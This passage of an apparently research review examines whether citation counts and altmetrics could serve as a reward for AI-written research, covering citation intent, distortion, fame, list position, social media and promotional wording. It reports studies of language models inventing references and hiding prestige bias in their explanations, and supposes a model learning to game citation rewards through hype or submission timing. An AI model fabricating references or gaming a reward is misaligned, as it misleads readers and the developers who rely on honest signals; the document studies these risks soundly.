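| Extends other people's work | 1% | 95% |

About a quarter of the citations were essential. Jurgens and colleagues searched for extra examples of some rare categories, so citations for motivation, future work and continuation are probably even rarer in ordinary papers than in their data.

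A later version of this dataset, ACL-ARC, has six categories and is now a standard benchmark. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other common benchmark, SciCite. It has about 11,000 citations from several fields and three categories: background, method and comparison of results. About 29% are method citations, according to *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025).

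Neither benchmark has a category for criticism. A paper that confirms Rivera's result and one that contradicts it would both count as comparisons. Jurgens and colleagues left out praise and criticism because earlier researchers had found that negative citations were rare and that labelling them was quite subjective.

Even the remaining categories require judgement. Jurgens and colleagues had two trained annotators label every citation, and then had to settle the disagreements. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) cites a study by Nishikawa and Koshiba (2024) in which GPT labelled citations at least as consistently as people did, but less accurately.

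### How well language models classify citations

Bezerra and Amancio tested eight open language models on both benchmarks and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the category's citations that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that category that are correct. Macro-F1 averages these scores across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

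The best prompts scored 0.62 on ACL-ARC and 0.76 on SciCite. Smaller models that the researchers trained on labelled citations did better, scoring 0.70 and 0.85. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve open models and found that training gave a similar advantage. The best model scored 0.69 on ACL-ARC and 0.87 on SciCite after training.

These scores probably understate what AI can do now, because both teams used fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Bezerra and Amancio's ACL-ARC results also come from only 92 citations.

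A stronger model still needs the right text. All eight models did worse when Bezerra and Amancio withheld the citing sentence and supplied only abstracts or author names. The citing sentence can also be misleading on its own. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of a paper that introduces a German dataset linked to ImageNet, a large image database, then describes and cites ImageNet in the next sentence. The citation looks like background unless it is read with the sentence before it, which shows that the new dataset depends on ImageNet.

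Giving the model a longer passage would solve this case, but it wouldn't help when authors leave out what influenced their work or add a reference because a reviewer demanded it.

### Explicit criticism is rare

Few authors openly dispute the papers they cite. In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015) examined 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles from the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists labelled 15,000 citations by hand, and the researchers used these to train a classifier for the rest. A citation counted as negative if it reported a failed replication, a disagreement or an inconsistency with earlier work.

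By this standard, 2.4% of citations were negative, and 7.1% of the cited papers received at least one. A smaller manual check of mathematics articles in *PLOS ONE* found 1.7%. The classifier may have missed politely worded criticism, but the definition also includes sentences that merely note a different result, so outright rejection must be even rarer.

Subtracting negative citations would therefore hardly change a typical paper's reward. It could be counterproductive, because the papers that attracted criticism were more prominent than average. Catalini and colleagues suggest that scientists criticise work they consider worth attention. They found that citations to criticised papers fell only slightly relative to similar uncriticised papers, and only after eight or more years.

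Researchers more often say nothing about doubtful work than criticize it. Those who do cite a discredited finding rarely mention the problem. For example, only 12% of papers citing findings that had failed to replicate acknowledged the failure.

### What citing authors report

Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, surveyed researchers about papers they had cited. They sampled papers published in 2000, 2005 and 2010 in 15 fields, taking equal numbers from every level of citation. They then found papers from 2015 that cited the sampled ones and emailed the corresponding authors of these citing papers in 2018. They asked each author about two references, including how much each reference had influenced the research choices in the citing paper. The five possible answers ran from "very minor" to "very major", which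 meant that the reference had motivated the entire project.

The researchers received answers from 9,380 authors about 17,154 references. After excluding self-citations, they found that 54% of references had minor or very minor influence, 18% had major or very major influence, and about 29% were in between.

Only 15% of the authors who were emailed the survey completed it, and people may not remember what influenced them three years earlier. But authors can report influences that the text doesn't show. For example, a method section may never mention the paper that gave someone the idea for the project, so studies of citation texts can overstate how many citations are superficial.

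The survey found that highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence on the work that cited them. One might expect their citations to be more superficial, since everyone knows famous papers and can add them to a list. Comparing references by the same author, the researchers estimated that the chance of major influence was 6% for a paper with one citation, 16% for a paper with 1,000 and 21% for a paper with 10,000. Highly cited papers may be better, or their fame may lead people to read them more carefully.

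In many fields, the chance that a citation reflected influence hardly varied among papers with 0 to 100 citations. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that raw counts are a reasonable proxy for influence for most papers. This supports using citations as a reward, but only as a measure of usefulness to later work.

### How unsupported claims gain authority

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced how many researchers came to accept a disputed claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations among them that concerned it.

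Ten papers reported original data on the disputed claim. Four, all from one laboratory, supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the critical papers, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had at most five each, out of the thousands in a typical sample. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about 2 for each critical paper.

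Authors mostly ignored the critical data, though nobody had refuted them, and some misreported them. One critical paper found none of the protein's precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation of the claim. Reviews then spread the error further. Of the citation chains supporting the claim, 95% passed through four reviews from one research group, none of which had new data on it.

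Authors also stated as fact that β amyloid appears before other damage, although some of the papers they cited had only proposed this as a hypothesis. Of the 37 citations for that claim, nine were to papers that did not discuss the timing.

Greenberg's study doesn't prove that the claim is false, and a single case can't show how often this happens. But Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*. They traced two figures through about 3,700 documents: that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. About 80% of the citation chains for the crop figure and 60% for the water figure ended in a document that had no supporting data or didn't contain the figure. From the available data, they calculate that the true values could be anywhere from 18%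 to 50% for crops and from 45% to 90% for water.

### Retracted papers and invented references

Papers are still cited after journals retract them. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covers 408 retracted papers with 5,693 citations, 47% of which came in a later year than the retraction. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the retraction, but 13 of the papers each received more than 100 citations afterwards.

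Retraction reduces citations. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median fell from 4 citations before retraction to 1 afterwards. Papers with "retraction" in their titles were cited no less than the others, which suggests that many authors don't check whether a paper has been retracted. In *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, 51% of retracted AI papers had above-average citation rates for their field, although this figure includes citations from both before and after retraction. A developer can use a database such as Retraction Watch to remove retracted papers from training data.

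Some papers cite work that doesn't exist because a language model made up the reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some references had always failed to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted the later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive. They estimate about 147,000 invented references for 2025 in the archives they studied.

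*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a much lower count from a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers in 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies about one fabricated reference for every seven papers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, but the gap leaves the true scale very uncertain.

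The growth in invented references is clearer. Topaz and colleagues' figure rose from one in 2,828 papers in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports an increase from 3 verified cases in 2025 to 17 in 2026 at the main US computing education conference.

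Invented references usually appear alongside real ones. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) audited 50 AI survey papers and found no invented references in 46 of them. Even in the two worst papers, only about 2% of references were invented. Reviewers can easily miss so few. When Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to publication, 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

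An invented reference adds nothing to a real paper's citation count, so it does little direct harm to a citation reward. The real references that language models suggest may matter more. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references also cite more productive and more highly cited authors in their real references than comparable papers do. Inexperienced authors might choose famous papers even without AI, but if language models cause the difference, citation counts will increasingly reflect which papers the models tend to suggest.

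### Counting only citations that build on a paper

A developer could try to improve the reward by counting only citations that use or extend a paper. In the example at the start, Rivera would get credit for the extended method but not for the failed test or the list of eleven names. Bezerra and Amancio report that filtering citations by purpose substantially changes which papers look central to a field.

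Counting only influential citations could change how papers rank without making the ranking better. The survey suggests that highly cited papers have a higher share of influential citations, so on average this filter would keep papers in the same order and widen the gaps between them. It would help most with papers whose share of influential citations is unusual for their citation count.

The filter would also make the reward noisier, because it would discard most of the data. Suppose two papers have 20 citations each, and every citation has an 18% chance of reflecting major influence. Each paper would have 3.6 influential citations on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so one could easily get 2 and the other 5 by chance. Classification errors would add more noise.

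The filter would make some systematic errors. Authors who use a dataset or code usually say so, but a theoretical result or a warning may change what people work on and still be cited only as background. A model trained on filtered counts would therefore learn to produce tools. In alignment, filtered counts could undervalue a paper that shows why a popular safety test doesn't work.

Filtering out background citations wouldn't have corrected the β amyloid claim either. Seventeen of the papers in Greenberg's network used the claim to justify experiments on animals or cells, and 31 of their 32 citations to the original data went to the four supportive papers. A classifier could reasonably label these citations as building on earlier work. They would then keep their full weight, while the filter removed many harmless background citations to other papers.

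Weighted counts might still track quality better than raw ones, but neither Bezerra and Amancio nor Teplitskiy and colleagues compared the two against independent expert ratings. The Italian papers described earlier could be used to test this, since two reviewers separately scored them for originality, rigour and impact. If weighting works, weighted counts should predict those scores better than raw counts do. The rigour scores would be especially informative, because people can build on a paper for years without checking whether it is right.

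## Fame, placement and social media: experiments on visibility

Researchers can only cite papers they know about. The survey of citing authors found that highly cited papers were more likely to influence later work, but it couldn't show whether those papers were better or just better known. Any comparison of well-known papers with obscure ones has this problem. Suppose the papers that a popular social media account shares average 30 citations, and other papers average 10. Sharing may have caused the extra 20, or the account's owner may have picked papers that would have got 30 anyway.

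Adjusting for journal and topic only partly helps, because the owner can see strengths in a paper that no dataset records. An experiment solves this by randomly choosing which papers get attention. If the owner tosses a coin for each paper, the shared and unshared papers will be equally good on average, so a large difference in later citations must come from the sharing. In a natural experiment, an accident determines which papers get attention.

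### Famous authors and citations

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He called this the Matthew effect, a form of cumulative advantage. The effect is hard to measure because eminent scientists may also do better work.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied scientists appointed to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour for biomedical researchers in the United States. The appointment brings a large research budget, which could improve the winners' later papers, so the researchers looked at papers published before the appointment, whose content could no longer change. They matched 3,636 of these to papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes but not the appointment. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had the same number of authors, and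 had nearly the same number of citations when the appointment was made.

Across all pairs, the winners' papers gained only a small and short-lived advantage. But papers from the year just before the appointment received 24 more citations than their matched controls over the next ten years, an increase of about a third over the controls' average of 68.

Even that figure may overstate the effect of fame. A paper less than a year old has hardly any citations, so matching on citation history is least effective for the papers where the effect appeared. The selection panel may have recognised promising new work before other scientists had time to cite it. Azoulay and colleagues checked that the extra citations didn't come from the scientific elite who staff such panels, but this doesn't rule out the panel's good judgement as an explanation.

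The boost was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals. It was also larger for papers on newer topics and for winners who had been less eminent. These differences make sense if readers rely on an author's reputation when a paper is hard to judge. Much alignment research is on new questions and appears outside journals, so fame may matter more there than in biomedicine.

A reward model trained to predict citations from a paper's text, without its authors' names, can still learn the effects of fame. If famous laboratories favour certain topics and methods, their extra citations raise the predicted score of any paper on those topics or using those methods, whoever wrote it. That reward would push a model trained on it towards the research programmes of established groups.

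### Famous authors and reviewers

Fame affects reviewers more clearly. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent one finance manuscript to hundreds of reviewers. Its authors, who worked at the same institute, were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The table covers the 313 reviewers who agreed to review before they saw any author's name.

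| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown researcher | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the figures and tables, which they could judge for themselves. An expert who can't check every step of a new paper may reasonably trust it more because of a laureate's careful past work, but that seems a weaker reason for rating figures and tables higher.

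The experiment used only one manuscript and an extreme difference in fame, so the gap between two ordinary authors is probably much smaller. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested a more typical range of authors at a computer science conference. Two of each paper's four reviewers could see the authors' names and affiliations, and two could not. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. For example, if 40% of reviewers who couldn't see this information would recommend a paper from a top company, about 58% of those who could see it would recommend the paper.

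Reviewers at this conference also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see authors' names bid more selectively. Some may have liked papers from top companies because they had chosen papers close to their interests. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design and methods.

Results from journal trials are more mixed. *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (Fox, 2023) reports on the largest trial, which covered 1,432 reviewed manuscripts at *Functional Ecology*. Authors from wealthier countries got better scores when reviewers knew who they were. Authors from poorer countries did about equally well either way, and the trial found no sign that naming authors affected men and women differently.

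Hilda Bastian, in PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, is less convinced. The trial's main analyses counted a rejection that invited a new submission as a good outcome, along with invitations to revise. Bastian also lists ten randomised trials of naming authors, most of which found no effect. Many were small, and some measured review quality rather than whether reviewers favoured prestigious authors. Together, the trials suggest that reviewers favour famous authors in some settings, by an amount that varies a lot.

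Reviewers can sometimes tell who wrote an anonymous manuscript. In the ecology trial, about 60% of reviewers of anonymous manuscripts said they knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of their guesses were at least partly right. Machine learning reviewers may find it even easier to identify authors, who often post preprints before review. Anonymous review should still make acceptance a fairer training label. For the same reason, a developer who asks people to rate a model's ideas should hide where each idea came from.

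### Language models and well-known papers

Language models now help researchers find papers, and they tend to suggest famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) looked at real papers that ten models suggested as references. The median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. That alone doesn't show a bias towards fame, since highly cited papers may be more relevant, and models may recall them better.

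In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and ten real papers to choose from. They then swapped the authors, venues and citation counts between prestigious and less prestigious papers, leaving every title and abstract unchanged. The models changed their recommendation in 2,328 of 5,940 cases (39%), and the changes tended to favour whichever paper now looked more prestigious. Some changes may have been random, because the models ran on default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different answers.

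In a pilot with three smaller models, the venue was the strongest cue and mattered more than twice as much as the citation count. Telling models to ignore prestige only partly reduced its effect on their choices. Mentions of prestige in their explanations fell by more, so a developer can't check for this bias by reading the explanations.

Models still favor some papers over others when all signs of prestige are removed. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers, with real titles and abstracts but invented authors and no citation counts. The models wrote short reviews that could each cite at most ten of the papers. The most cited tenth of papers received 23% to 30% of all citations, compared with about 16% under random choice. Models from different companies largely preferred the same papers.

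Eight human experts who chose from the same sets showed no such shared preference, though one of them made most of the choices and all the papers were on a single topic. The models may have learned which papers the field already cites, or they may all favor a certain kind of abstract. In either case, as models write more literature reviews, citation counts will depend more on that shared preference. Training a model on those counts would then partly reward it for writing what other models tend to cite.

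### Position in a list

A paper's place in a list is a cleaner test of visibility than fame, because readers learn nothing about the author from it. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, announces new papers every weekday in roughly the order they arrived. In the early 2000s, the astrophysics list had about 30 papers a day, and only the first two fitted on a reader's screen.

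Papers at the top of the list ended up with more citations, but many authors had aimed for the top. Submissions spiked in the ten minutes after the daily 4 p.m. deadline. These authors may have had better papers to promote, so Haque and Ginsparg (2009) looked separately at papers that reached the top by accident, such as those that arrived later on days when few authors had rushed to submit.

| arXiv section, 2002 to 2004 | Extra median citations for all papers in first place | The same, for papers there by accident |
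|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% |
| High-energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% |
| High-energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% |

A single day at the top of the list was thus enough to raise citations several years later. In astrophysics, the full difference was almost twice the accidental one, because authors' own choices accounted for the rest. The accidental figure is less certain because it rests on only 147 first-place astrophysics papers. The follow-up *Last but not Least* (2010) found that papers near the end of the list also gained readers and citations, which is consistent with a visibility effect because some readers see the list in reverse order.

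A second natural experiment comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which emails a weekly list of new economics working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015, the order depended on when staff finished checking each paper, which authors couldn't predict. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the paper listed first got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The citation estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from close to zero to more than 50%. After seeing the results, the NBER began to randomise the order.

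These effects are large for such a trivial cause, but they would do little harm to a reward. Suppose the logarithms of citation counts in a field have a standard deviation of 1.2. A paper with a 30% boost from its position would then have more citations than a randomly chosen other paper 56% of the time, instead of 50%. Accidental position is also unrelated to what a paper says, so a reward model can't learn to exploit it. The part of the effect that comes from authors promoting their own papers is more worrying, because a system that submits its own papers could learn to time its submissions.

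### How early citations can snowball

Surprisingly, a paper's position on one day can still matter years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produce a few early citations, which then lead to more. This could happen through an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices because they think those choices reflect more information than their own judgement does.

Suppose two papers describe rival methods, and one method is better. Ana, Ben and Chloe will each cite one of the papers. Each has a 70% chance of judging correctly which method is better and can see which papers the others have already cited.

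Ana has nobody to copy, so she cites the paper she prefers. If Ben agrees with her, he cites the same paper. If he disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume he cites the paper he prefers. Suppose Ana and Ben both cited paper A. Chloe prefers paper B, but two people's judgements outweigh her own, so she cites A too. Later readers can't infer her preference from her citation, so they face the same choice she did, and they all cite A.

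There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that Ana and Ben are both wrong, in which case everyone after them cites the worse paper. A hundred citations can then reflect the judgement of only two people. If Ana and Ben disagree, the next two readers are in the same position Ana and Ben were in. The field eventually settles on the worse paper about 16% of the time, or 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49). If a hundred readers judged the papers independently, a majority would almost never prefer the worse one.

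Ana's choice matters most, and the order of a list can influence it. If she reads only the first paper in the morning's email, the order of the papers may determine which method the field adopts.

Real researchers can cite both papers, and they learn more when they try the methods themselves. This should break many cascades in machine learning, where people often run the methods they cite. Cascades are more likely for claims that few people check, including those in much conceptual work on alignment. Forum voters who see a post's karma before they vote could copy each other in the same way.

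### News coverage and social media

Haque and Ginsparg recount that Phillips and colleagues showed in 1991 that journal articles with newspaper coverage received more citations. A strike provided a natural experiment to test whether editors had just picked the best articles. During the strike, a newspaper kept preparing stories that it couldn't distribute, and the articles in those stories didn't get the same boost. The coverage itself therefore seems to have caused much of the difference.

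Most of the evidence on social media is correlational. Bornmann's 2015 meta-analysis, *Alternative Metrics in Scientometrics*, pooled earlier studies of how well altmetrics correlate with citations.

| Source of the count | Correlation with citations | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.003 | 50% |
| Blog posts | 0.12 | 54% |
| Saves in CiteULike, a reference manager | 0.23 | 57% |
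| Saves in Mendeley | 0.51 | 67% |

People who save a paper in a reference manager such as Mendeley are often preparing to cite it, so Mendeley counts are close to early citation counts. Anyone can tweet about a paper, and people share many papers because they are funny, alarming or about health. The studies date from Twitter's earlier years, so the figures may differ now.

Two randomised trials tested whether tweets cause citations, and their results conflict. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (2021), Luc and colleagues randomly assigned 112 articles on heart and chest surgery to be tweeted or not tweeted by a network of surgeons. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7.

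Branch and colleagues, life scientists with large Twitter followings, ran a larger trial, *Controlled Experiment Finds No Detectable Citation Bump from Twitter Promotion* (2024). From each of 11 journals, they repeatedly picked five articles from the same month at random, tweeted about one and left the other four as controls, for a total of 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. Downloads of the tweeted articles immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the controls. After three years, the tweeted articles had 7% to 12% more citations, depending on the database, but the difference was not statistically significant.

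Differences between the trials could explain part of the disagreement:

- **Sample:** Luc and colleagues tweeted about half as many articles and followed them for only one year. If a tweet mainly makes citations come sooner, the gap will look largest early on.
- **Field:** Heart and chest surgery is a small specialty, so one network can reach many of the people who might cite an article. The other trial covered journals from several life sciences.
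- **Account:** The surgeons' followers were largely colleagues. Popular science communicators have many followers who will never write a paper, or who work in another field.

Even so, a more than fourfold difference from tweets is hard to believe when first place in an email to 23,000 economists raised citations by about 27%. Phil Davis, who studies scholarly publishing, reanalysed the surgery trial in 2020 and found no citation benefit. The larger trial deserves more weight, although it can't rule out a modest effect. If the logarithms of citation counts within a journal have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the larger trial's margin of error would be roughly 17 percentage points either way, so the true increase could be 25%.

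In an earlier experiment described by Haque and Ginsparg, Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles in eleven journals free to read. The free articles got more downloads, but a year later they were no more likely than the others to have been cited.

Machine learning might be different, because many researchers use a few popular accounts to find new papers. In *Tweets to Citations* (2024), Weissburg and colleagues studied more than 8,000 papers, including papers shared by two such accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. The shared papers had two to three times the median citations of matched papers from the same year and venue on similar topics.

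This study can't show how much of the gap the accounts caused, because their owners chose what to share. Two papers from the same conference on the same topic can differ greatly in quality, and someone who reads new papers every day will often notice. The owners also share papers when they are new, so unlike the biomedical papers, these have no citation history to match on. In the arXiv data, authors' choices accounted for almost half of the first-place advantage in astrophysics, even though they chose only when to submit. The two accounts' effect on citations is therefore probably well below a doubling, though it may be larger than the effect in the life sciences. The owners could measure it by listing the papers they would be happy to share each day and leaving out a few at random.

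### Altmetrics as an early reward

Altmetrics arrive within days or weeks, so a developer could use them to reward a model for papers it had written recently, but would need to know how much validity is lost by doing so.

Tweet counts had a pooled correlation with citations close to zero, and they matched REF scores only weakly in most fields. They are also easy to increase without improving a paper. In the trial by Branch and colleagues, the team tweeted about articles chosen at random, which were therefore no better on average than the controls. Three years later, the tweeted articles still had 81% higher Altmetric scores, which are weighted totals of a paper's online attention, but no detectable rise in citations. A model trained on these scores would have learned to reward publicity.

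Reference manager saves are a better choice because in many fields (though not computer science) they matched REF scores almost as well as citations did. They could give a developer an early estimate of which papers researchers plan to use. But most of these data date from when neither authors nor AI systems had much reason to inflate the counts, which would be easy to do because saving a paper takes one click. Saves are therefore safer for checking a model's progress than for training it, as long as the model cannot influence them.

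## Effects of titles, readability and promotional language

The wording of a paper can also affect how many people read and cite it, even when the research stays the same. This is a bigger problem for a reward signal than a lucky position in a mailing list, because a language model controls every word it writes.

Most studies of wording measure some feature of the text in many papers and compare it with the papers' citation counts. They have the same weakness as correlational studies of fame, because authors who write differently may also do different research.

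### Titles

*The advantage of short paper titles* (Letchford, Moat and Preis, 2015) looked at the 20,000 most cited papers from each year between 2007 and 2013. Among papers from 2010, those with shorter titles tended to have more citations, but Kendall's tau was only −0.07. This means that in a random pair, the paper with the shorter title would have more citations about 53% of the time. Adjusting for the journal reduced this to 51%, and for papers from 2011 to 2013 the relationship disappeared.

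Much of the link between title length and citations seems to come from differences between journals. Prestigious journals, for example, may limit title length. The sample also covers less than 2% of the papers published in those years, so it provides little evidence about ordinary papers. Smaller studies conflict, with one finding more citations for longer titles and another finding no relationship.

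A news story, *Size matters for science paper writers, study finds* (2015), quotes Letchford as saying that each extra character in a title was associated with about 1.78% fewer citations in 2011. At that rate, a title 20 characters longer would be associated with 30% fewer citations. The 1.78% figure matches a separate regression in the paper but is hard to reconcile with the rank comparison, which found no link between title length and citations for 2011 after adjusting for the journal. The story adds that earlier studies linked colons in titles to a paper's success or failure.

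### Jargon and plain words

Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, studied 21,486 articles on caves, a subject that draws researchers from many disciplines. According to Science's *Want other scientists to cite you?* (2021), they took about 1,500 jargon terms from glossaries. Citations dropped steeply when jargon made up at least 1% of the abstract, in both cave journals and multidisciplinary ones. The comparison adjusts for a paper's age, but papers on narrow topics may need more jargon and also have fewer potential readers.

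By contrast, a much larger study, *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (Weinberger, Evans and Allesina, 2015), found that abstracts had fewer citations if they were shorter or used more easy words. It analysed more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines, adjusting for age, journal, and numbers of authors and references. The effects were modest. A one-standard-deviation change in a feature was associated with at most 7.2% fewer citations (for shorter abstracts in geology) or 4.6% more (for words that signal novelty in mathematics).

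Results differed between disciplines for only three of the fifteen features. Short sentences were associated with more citations only in mathematics and physics. The present tense was associated with more citations in biology and psychology but fewer in chemistry and physics. Avoiding hedges such as "somewhat" was associated with more citations in chemistry but fewer in biology and physics.

Weinberger and colleagues suspect that long, specific abstracts do better because they match more searches. This could reconcile their result with the cave study. "Reinforcement learning" is a technical phrase, but every machine learning researcher knows it and may search for it, while a term known only to a few cave biologists is difficult and rarely searched for. The best wording may be technical terms that the intended readers already use.

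Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, provide better evidence for this. They identified new concepts in biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009 and recorded which fields adopted each one. They also counted how many words in the abstracts introducing each concept were common in each field. When they compared fields' adoption of the same concept, a one-standard-deviation increase in familiar words raised a field's chance of adopting it by more than 5 percentage points.

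The concept's quality can't explain this difference, because the concept is the same, but its relevance might explain some of it. An abstract about immunity in fruit flies contains words familiar to immunologists, partly because it is about immunity. Berkes and Gaetani adjust for each concept's main subject, but this may miss finer differences in relevance.

### Promotional words

Several studies use a dictionary of 139 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented". Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, applied it to 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Each additional percentage point of promotional words, or about two words per abstract, was associated with 14% more citations a year. Adjusting for journal, year, broad field, number of authors and other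 features reduced this to 9%.

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in grant proposals. Its largest sample was 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. An extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other factors. For a proposal with a typical number of promotional words, this would raise the chance of funding from about 15% to 20%. Publications from the more promotional grants also appeared in journals with higher impact factors, though the study didn't measure the publications' own citations.

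Authors may use more promotional words when they know their work is better. Peng and colleagues found that more promotional proposals also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, which was their measure of innovativeness. Some words in the dictionary, such as "first", "largest" and "reproducible", can also be factual, as when an author has run the largest trial.

Promotional language might instead attract attention by itself. The measure of innovativeness did not predict funding, so promotional words can't have helped proposals get grants just by drawing reviewers to those that scored well on it. The words could still have reflected merits that the measure misses.

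Peng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of promotional words by replacing them with neutral synonyms, so that "revolutionary innovation" became "different innovation". A language model rated most of the altered proposals as less positive. But removing positive words lowers a positivity score almost by definition, and no reviewer read the altered proposals.

The link between promotional words and citations has weakened over time, while the link between promotional words and social media attention has grown. Stavrova and colleagues' estimates imply that if a one-percentage-point increase in the share of promotional words was associated with 9% more citations in 2007, it was associated with roughly 16% more in 1991 but only 2% more in 2023. Readers may have become used to hype, or hype may have become more common in ordinary papers.

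These studies don't show which explanation is right, but a reward based on promotional words would be unsafe either way. Even if human authors mostly reserve "groundbreaking" for their best work, rewarding the word wouldn't teach a model to do the same.

### The same papers with and without editing

An experiment can separate the effect of writing from that of content by changing only the writing. For *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross collected 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed. Thirty economists then each judged five papers in their original form and five others in their edited form. Only six guessed that the study was about writing. Eighteen writing experts also rated the papers.

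| Effect of editing | All papers | Poorly written originals | Well-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, rated by writing experts | +0.60 SD | +1.04 SD | +0.17 SD |
| Overall quality, rated by economists | +0.20 SD | +0.29 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Chance of accepting the paper for a conference | +8.4 points | +11.1 points | +5.8 points |
| Expected chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 points | +5.1 points | +3.0 points |

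Editing improved economists' opinions of research that had not changed. An increase of 0.2 standard deviations is small. It means a random edited paper would outscore a random original about 56% of the time. The benefit looks larger for poorly written papers than for better-written ones, but that difference could easily be chance in the economists' ratings of overall quality and conference acceptance.

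The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick screening. A reviewer who spends hours on a paper may disregard bad prose or give up on reading it. An experiment by Armstrong (1980), which Feld and colleagues discuss, found that experts rated clearer writing lower, but it tested only the conclusions of four management papers.

### What language models changed

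Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. This changed what readers can infer about a paper from its polished prose.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints from three archives. They used abstracts to detect help from language models, and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. Among preprints from 2023 onwards that showed no sign of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be. The researchers found the same reversal for promotional language, and again for complexity when they used review scores for 7,243 submissions to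 ICLR 2024 as the outcome instead of publication.

Complex writing probably didn't cause the human papers' success. In the editing experiment, editors made introductions slightly simpler, and economists liked the papers more. Complexity may instead have been a sign of technical depth or careful authors.

The study can't show that language models caused the reversal. Its detector can miss text that authors have heavily edited, and people who use AI may differ from those who don't. The data also end in mid-2024, before much better models came out.

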